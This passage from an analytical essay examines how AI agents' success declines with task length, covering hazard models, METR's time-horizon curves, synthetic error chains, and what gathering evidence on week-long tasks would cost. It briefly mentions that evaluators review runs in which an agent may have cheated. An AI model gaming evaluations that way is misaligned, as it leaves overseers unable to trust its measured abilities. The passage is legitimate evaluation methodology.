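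Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy per step fell as the runs went on. If it had stayed at 99%, a model would have had an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text also had an effect. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns if the earlier answers were correct, but errors in those answers made them less accurate too.

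Self-conditioning can't explain when the first mistake occurs, because until then the history contains no mistakes to copy. If a single mistake ruins the task, the success curve depends only on how accurate the model is when its history is correct. For the largest models, that accuracy barely changed over 100 turns. Self-conditioning matters more on tasks where an agent can recover from a mistake, because it makes further mistakes more likely when the agent needs to fix the first one.

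Qwen3 models that reasoned, writing out intermediate work before answering, were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. The test removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their old answers, which may be why the errors didn't affect them. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not do more than six additions at once with 80% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the lengths are out of date, but the jump shows that a change in method can greatly increase the task length at which a model fails.

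### Several hazards in one run

A single run can contain constant and rising hazards at once. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a 400-step ledger in 20 runs and Serval scored separately, at each step, whether it counted the records, processed the current one, and recognised codes that had appeared before.

- The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps.
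- Errors in processing the current record stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step throughout, although the data do not rule out a moderate rise.
- The hazard of misjudging whether a code was a repeat rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

The rise happened because the task became harder. Repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier could occur only late in the run, and the model missed some of them. It also began to mistake new codes for old ones, perhaps because it had seen so many. When a code had appeared only 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed the repeat no more often late in the run than early on. Steps with identical instructions can therefore differ in difficulty, because later steps may depend on more of what came before.

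The larger Qwen3-32B tended to fail early or not at all. Five of its 20 runs contained a mistake within 25 steps. At that rate, only about 1% of runs would last 400 steps without a mistake, but six of the 20 did. Serval treats this as a pattern to confirm, because the difference from the smaller model was not significant after the strictest statistical correction. If the pattern is confirmed, even runs of one synthetic task can differ enough to produce a long tail.

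### Why METR's curves fall more gradually

The table compares how gradually success declines, measured as the difference between the task lengths at 80% and 20% success, divided by the length at 50%. The values for the exponential, Weibull and log-logistic are calculated from their formulas.

| Curve | Distance from 80% to 20% success, relative to the 50% length |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' 19 curves | 0.61 to 1.55 |
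| Exponential | 2.0 |
| Weibull with κ = 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Log-logistic with β = 0.87 | 4.7 |

The last two rows have slopes typical of fits to METR's tasks. A Weibull curve would need κ between about 1.3 and 3.1 to fall as abruptly as the synthetic curves.

METR's suite mixes many kinds of work, as Ord noted of the original 170 tasks, and this alone could account for the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 50% success at 21 steps on letter replacement, 89 on operator strings and 344 on addition. Suppose success on each task falls abruptly, following a Weibull curve with κ = 2. Because the three drops come at different lengths, the average declines more gently, from 65% at 40 steps to 30% at 180. That is a drop of 0.68 in the log-odds per doubling of length, close to METR's average of roughly 0.6.

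The other difference is that METR's agents can often repair mistakes, whereas one wrong edit in the cipher task usually makes the whole attempt fail. Repair changes how fast success falls, but it doesn't necessarily change the shape of the curve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run may pick up an error, and a contaminated one may recover or fail irreversibly.

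Suppose a clean run has a 1% chance per step of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. If the agent never repairs errors, it has a 50% chance of lasting about 90 steps. If it has a 20% chance per step of repairing an error, the number of steps rises to about 360, and with a 45% chance, to about 710. In all three cases, the hazard soon becomes nearly constant, so success declines geometrically. Uniform difficulty is therefore a better explanation than irreparable errors for why the exponential does well in Mittal's experiments and poorly on METR's suite.

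An agent's chance of repairing an error may change during a run. In repeated runs on the tool-use benchmark Toolathlon, with the model and task held fixed, a call that departed from the usual sequence was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point increase in the chance that the next call would also depart from it. If errors accumulate and make repair less likely, the hazard can rise even if the agent makes new errors at a steady rate.

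### From repeated steps to real projects

An agent working on a real project can run tests, undo a change or give up on an approach that isn't working. With a command line, it could also replace letters or add up a list of numbers by writing a short program, so the cliffs that Hou and colleagues measured are weak evidence of how the same models would do on that work with tools. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, but it may not even be necessary for an agent that can do the arithmetic with a program.

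They also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings, using published notes on failed runs. They judged that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping benchmark, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Many of these agents repeated an action that had already failed. The judgements are subjective, and the notes cover only failed runs, so they can't show how often an agent made a mistake and recovered.

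Serval's later tests show how much recovery can depend on outside information. When Serval changed one count in the model's history to a wrong value, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When an exact reminder of the right count preceded every message, the model corrected itself within two steps in all 20. With only a single reminder, 5 of the 15 runs in which the count had gone wrong never recovered, and 4 recovered but later went wrong again.

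A test suite or a written list of finished work might serve as such a reminder in a software project. But Serval's reminder came from a program that always had the right answer, and much of the work in a week-long project has no such check. Irrelevant text can also cause errors. The count never went wrong without it, but when Serval inserted it before every step, the count went wrong in all 20 of the 400-step runs. Real projects fill an agent's context with old output and abandoned attempts, so they could be harder than a clean chain of the same length, even though they offer more chances to recover.

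Synthetic chains are good for testing causes because researchers can change the history, the reminders or the length and keep the rest fixed. They can't provide the success curve for forty-hour projects, because that curve depends on how much real projects vary in difficulty and how often agents notice and repair their mistakes. In a synthetic chain, the researcher sets both by choosing the steps.

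## Ways to gather more evidence on long tasks

Evidence on how often agents complete weeks-long projects has to come from longer tasks or from work that people already give to agents. In its January note, METR planned to add most of the remaining HCAST tasks and some new ones, which it did that month in Time Horizon 1.1. It also mentioned other benchmarks and randomised trials. Such trials usually measure how much AI speeds people up, not how an agent's success declines with task length.

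Kinniment and colleagues extended the suite's range in November by adding longer tasks. But if most of the new tasks' lengths are estimates, they will have the same timing errors as the old ones. Models can't yet take over the work of writing tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations for the same update, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

In April 2026, the research institute Epoch AI presented MirrorCode, a benchmark built with METR in which agents rewrite existing programs. Epoch reported that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task it believes would take an engineer weeks. Researchers can score such tasks automatically, whatever their length, by comparing the new program's behavior with the original's. But a working program is an unusually complete specification, and few projects of that length start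 with one. METR staff say that the tasks turned out to be less representative than hoped, and that agents seem to have partly saturated the benchmark during its development.

### What timing new tasks would cost

To tell whether a log-logistic or a Weibull describes an agent with a 12-hour horizon, roughly that of Opus 4.6, researchers would need about 120 independent tasks of 192 hours, each nearly five working weeks long. This assumes the slopes used in earlier examples (β = 0.8 and κ = 0.577). Having two people attempt each task would take 46,080 hours, 18 times all the human time that went into METR's 2025 suite. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the attempts would cost about $4.6 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks, compared with about $250,000 for the 2025 suite at the same rate.

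The real cost would probably be higher. People succeeded in only about half of their attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. At that rate, both people would fail on about a quarter of the new tasks. Getting two successful timings per task would take around 470 attempts and $9 million, if failed attempts last as long as successful ones. Opus 4.6 also seems to have a slope nearer 0.6, which raises the number of tasks needed from 120 to 270. Even two attempts at each of those would cost $10.4 million.

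Running the agents takes time too. METR makes about 1,000 runs to evaluate one model. In theory these take a day, but an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need fixing, and people must review runs in which the agent may have cheated. METR also checks whether the agent was allowed enough tokens, the units of text a model processes. This check matters more on long tasks, since an agent that runs out of tokens near the end fails for a reason unrelated to its ability.

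Agents may also improve faster than researchers can build tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take that number literally because it rests on so few long tasks. But if horizons double every four months, a suite that takes a year to build would need tasks eight times as long as those needed today to extend as far beyond the newest agent's horizon, which would raise the cost from $4.6 million to $37 million.

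Researchers could avoid this increase by testing the older agent on the new tasks, if its developer still offers it. They would then learn the shape of that agent's curve, but would still have to assume that newer agents' curves have the same shape.

### Which tasks to add

Longer tasks separate the curves better but take longer to time, so the best length is a compromise. The table shows the human time needed to reject the log-logistic if the Weibull were true, for the agent with a 12-hour horizon. It assumes one successful timing per task and no error in the recorded length.

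| Task length | Multiple of the horizon | Tasks needed | Human hours | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 4 | 1,200 | 58,000 | $5.8 million |
| 96 hours | 8 | 270 | 26,000 | $2.6 million |
| 144 hours | 12 | 160 | 23,000 | $2.3 million |
| 192 hours | 16 | 120 | 23,000 | $2.3 million |
| 384 hours | 32 | 100 | 38,000 | $3.8 million |

Tasks around 12 to 16 times as long as the horizon provide the evidence at the lowest cost. Researchers would also need tasks near the horizon to locate where the success curve crosses 50%. Tasks far below the horizon are much cheaper, but they are a poor substitute because, as Hamilton notes, short tasks differ in kind from long ones, so failures on them may not reflect what happens on long tasks.

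With a fixed budget, it is usually better to time more tasks than to time each task more often. If true lengths scatter around single timings as widely as METR suggests in its March note, the two curves' predictions for a group of 192-hour tasks move closer together. The number of tasks needed to tell them apart then rises from 120 to about 215 with one timing per task, 170 with two, or 145 with four. These designs need 215, 340 and 580 timings in total, which cost $4.1 million, $6.5 million and $11.1 million. One timing per task is cheaper than two as long as writing an extra task costs less than about $50,000. Researchers would still want to time some tasks several times, since they can't otherwise tell how much people's times vary.

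The new tasks should also come from new families. If tasks in a family have a correlation of 0.5, the second adds only a third as much information as an unrelated task would, and even a very large family can't provide more than twice as much information as one task. Extra runs of the same task need no human timing, but they add even less. Given how often GPT-5's runs agree, unlimited runs of one task would provide only 1.5 times as much information as a single run.

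### Cheaper ways to measure length

Experts can estimate a task's length without doing it. If their errors are as large as METR found, and as often too high as too low, about 300 tasks with estimated lengths would distinguish the curves as well as 215 tasks timed once each, and would save more than 40,000 hours of work.

A systematic error would be much more serious. Suppose experts estimate short tasks correctly but double the length of long ones, so that tasks recorded at 192 hours really take 96. An agent with a 12-hour horizon whose success rate follows the Weibull would pass 10.0% of them. The log-logistic predicts 9.8% at 192 hours, so it would appear to fit almost perfectly despite being wrong, and adding more estimated tasks would not reveal the mistake. METR's January note describes a related concern from METR researcher Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in the lengths of long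 tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

Researchers could check for this by timing a random sample of the estimated tasks. If the errors are similar in size to those METR found, 30 timings would measure the average error to within a factor of about 1.6 and cost $576,000 for 192-hour tasks. That isn't precise enough, because an error of that size could still hide more than half of the difference between the two curves. With 100 timings, the factor falls to about 1.3 and the cost rises to $1.9 million. The sample would also have to include tasks that people fail to finish, since the estimates for those may be the least accurate.

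A job's price is another possible measure of its length, but it has worked badly so far. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, whose prices should be a reasonable guide to the hours they take. OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. METR's January note mentions this result without explaining it.

Records of finished projects would provide lengths of hundreds of hours at little cost, because somebody has already paid for the work. They raise other problems:

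- Dates in a project's history show when people saved their work, not how many hours they spent on it.
- The team usually knew the project well, so lengths from project records could be much shorter than METR's timings of outsiders for the same work.
- Abandoned projects rarely appear among finished ones, which leaves out some of the hardest work.
- If the project is public, the agent may have seen the solution in training.

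Project records would be most useful at task lengths where researchers then check them against a sample of timed tasks. If researchers combined the records directly with METR's recorded times, the success curve would have a break at the length where one source replaces the other.

### Checkpoints and nested tasks

Most runs on a task far beyond an agent's horizon fail, and a pass/fail score doesn't show how far the agent got. Researchers could add checkpoints to the task, for example after 12, 24, 48 and 96 hours' worth of work in a 192-hour task. This takes little extra human time, because the person being timed can note when they reach each checkpoint. Someone who gives up after 100 hours would still provide four usable times.

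Partial credit is harder to interpret than a pass. An agent may reach the 48-hour checkpoint with a design that makes the rest of the project impossible. A list of checkpoints also shows the agent how to divide up the work, which is often part of the difficulty of a long project. And checkpoints don't increase the number of runs that reach the end, so the success rate at 192 hours stays just as uncertain unless researchers assume a formula for how success declines with task length.

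Zhao proposes nested tasks, in which researchers cut one project to several lengths and run an agent on each version repeatedly. Each version would be a complete task with its own instructions and test of success. The results would show how the agent's success changes as the project gets longer.

The earlier agent has a half-life of one hour on the harder half of its projects and eight hours on the easier half. Because the hazard within each project is constant, the agent passes the four-hour versions twice in a row as often as it passes the eight-hour versions once, 25.2% of the time. If the hazard instead rose over time, as it does when k = 2, and success at four hours stayed the same, the agent would pass the eight-hour versions only 12.5% of the time.

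Because the projects are the same at both lengths, this test doesn't need Zhao's assumption that short and long tasks vary equally in difficulty. It also doesn't need a formula for the success curve. In this example, distinguishing a constant hazard from k = 2 takes about 120 projects, each run twice in its four-hour version and once in its eight-hour version. Timing each eight-hour version once would cost about $96,000 at $100 an hour. Finding out how risk changes within a project is therefore far cheaper than measuring success on five-week tasks, but it doesn't show how often agents complete those tasks.

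A rising hazard could still have several causes. The last part of a project might be harder than the first for any agent, because the pieces then have to work together. Zhao suggests planting errors during some runs. This would help researchers separate the effects of earlier mistakes, and of the agent's ability to recover from them, from the effects of differences between projects. Researchers would also have to find projects they can cut at several points and still score. Such projects may be unusually orderly, in which case the results would have some of the weaknesses of synthetic chains.

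### Records of real use

Companies already have records of agents doing long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Both the task lengths and the success rates are estimates.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

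If we use the geometric midpoints of the two bands, the October rates imply a log-logistic slope of about 0.66, similar to Opus 4.6's slope on METR's suite, but a 50% horizon of only about two hours. Two success rates aren't enough to tell which curve is right, because a log-logistic and a Weibull can both pass exactly through them. At forty hours, the log-logistic predicts 13% success and the Weibull 9%.

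In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents have much shorter horizons in real work than on benchmarks. Naam attributes part of the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks with clear-cut scoring. METR's findings support this, since agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's results suggest.

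That comparison over time is less convincing, because users choose which tasks to give to agents. Suppose an agent would complete 60% of the easiest fifth of forty-hour tasks and 2% of the rest, or about 14% overall. If users give it all the easy tasks and only a tenth of the others, its recorded success rate will be 43%. As agents improve, users may hand over more of the hard tasks, and the recorded rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. This could well have happened at OpenAI, where the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October.

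Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If one kind of work is more common among long tasks, success rates will change with task length for that reason alone.

Long projects can also disappear from the records when users split them into parts. A person might give an agent a forty-hour project as ten four-hour requests and correct its mistakes after each one. The records would show ten short tasks and no long one, and the project's success would depend partly on the person's corrections. To measure the agent alone, companies would have to assign it some whole projects at random and let it finish them without help.

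Even then, somebody has to judge whether the agent succeeded, and small errors matter more when success is rare. Suppose an agent completes 3% of its long projects, and the worker or AI model checking the results mistakenly accepts one failure in ten. The recorded success rate will be about 13%. That is higher than the log-logistic's prediction for tasks at 16 times the horizon, even though the true rate matches the Weibull's. To measure this error, companies would need experts to check a sample of accepted results.

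### Asking workers to rate the results

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected ratings on a much larger scale. They started from the US Labor Department's catalogue of job tasks and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. For 6,648 of these tasks, they gathered 12,078 specific examples and gave each to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the work reported how long each example takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A score of at least 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

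Across more than 60,000 ratings, the models succeeded 60% of the time. The examples ranged in length from less than a minute to over a week, yet the success rate barely fell. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points. By comparison, METR reports an average slope for single agents of 0.6 per doubling, or about 2.0 per tenfold increase. The curve fitted to the ratings gives 63% success on one-hour tasks and 53% on forty-hour tasks. Extending OpenAI's October figures to forty hours gives 9 to 13%.

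Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for the shallow slope. Errors in the reported task lengths would flatten it, but the lengths would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 in the median case to explain the difference from METR's data. METR's estimates are typically off by a factor of about two. Leaving METR's shortest tasks out of the comparison changed little. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work is a more likely explanation, since METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer and theirs often don't.

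The field of work can't be the whole explanation, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was only 0.29. The format of the test probably mattered more. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the model had to reply in at most 700 words, without opening files or working with other people. A report might take someone three days because they have to collect figures and talk to colleagues. If the prompt already contains what they learned, only the writing is left. Mertens and colleagues point out that 84% of the answers were under 600 words, so the limit rarely restricted them. But this also suggests that few tasks required much finished work, however long they take a person.

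Newer leading models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, with slopes of 0.28 and 0.27. This supports the idea that the curve keeps its shape as agents improve. But larger models had a steeper slope than smaller ones (0.32 versus 0.23), because their advantage was greatest on short tasks.

Worker ratings like these can't distinguish the long tail of the log-logistic from that of the Weibull. For the leading models, predicted success rates for nearly all the examples lie between 44% and 67%, where most reasonable curves agree. The slope is so shallow that the fitted curve wouldn't fall to 10% until a task took over a million years. To learn about the tail from worker ratings, researchers would have to give agents whole projects, with the files and tools people use, and pay the workers to examine the results thoroughly.

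### Difficulty may change beyond thirty hours

Even perfectly timed and scored tasks could give a surprising result. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty for AI models could level off or rise more steeply beyond the present range of task lengths. It could level off because, as Hamilton observes, some tasks are very long without being difficult. A person may need weeks to convert a large program to another programming language, even though no single part of the work is hard. Difficulty could rise more steeply if longer tasks more often require research that no agent can yet do.

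A change in difficulty beyond thirty hours could affect success by more than the difference between the log-logistic and the Weibull. For example, the agent with a 12-hour horizon and β = 0.8 passes about 33% of thirty-hour tasks. The table shows its success on 192-hour tasks for different changes in difficulty beyond thirty hours.

| Beyond thirty hours | Success at 192 hours |
|---|---|
| Difficulty stops rising | 33% |
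| Difficulty keeps rising at the same rate | 10% |
| Difficulty rises twice as fast | 2% |

The matching Weibull predicts a 3% success rate on 192-hour tasks. If researchers tested only tasks of that length and found a success rate of 2 or 3%, they might conclude that the Weibull was also right for shorter tasks, even if the log-logistic had described success correctly up to thirty hours and difficulty rose faster after that.

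Nguyen and Fithian recommend estimating each task's difficulty from which AI models solve it, then plotting difficulty against the time humans take. This plot could reveal a bend that a straight-line fit would miss, but it only works if some agents pass some of the new tasks. Researchers would therefore do better to spread new tasks over several lengths, such as 30, 60, 120 and 192 hours, than to put them all at the length that best separates two particular curves. This would take more tasks in total to tell the log-logistic from the Weibull, but researchers could also see whether the decline follows neither.
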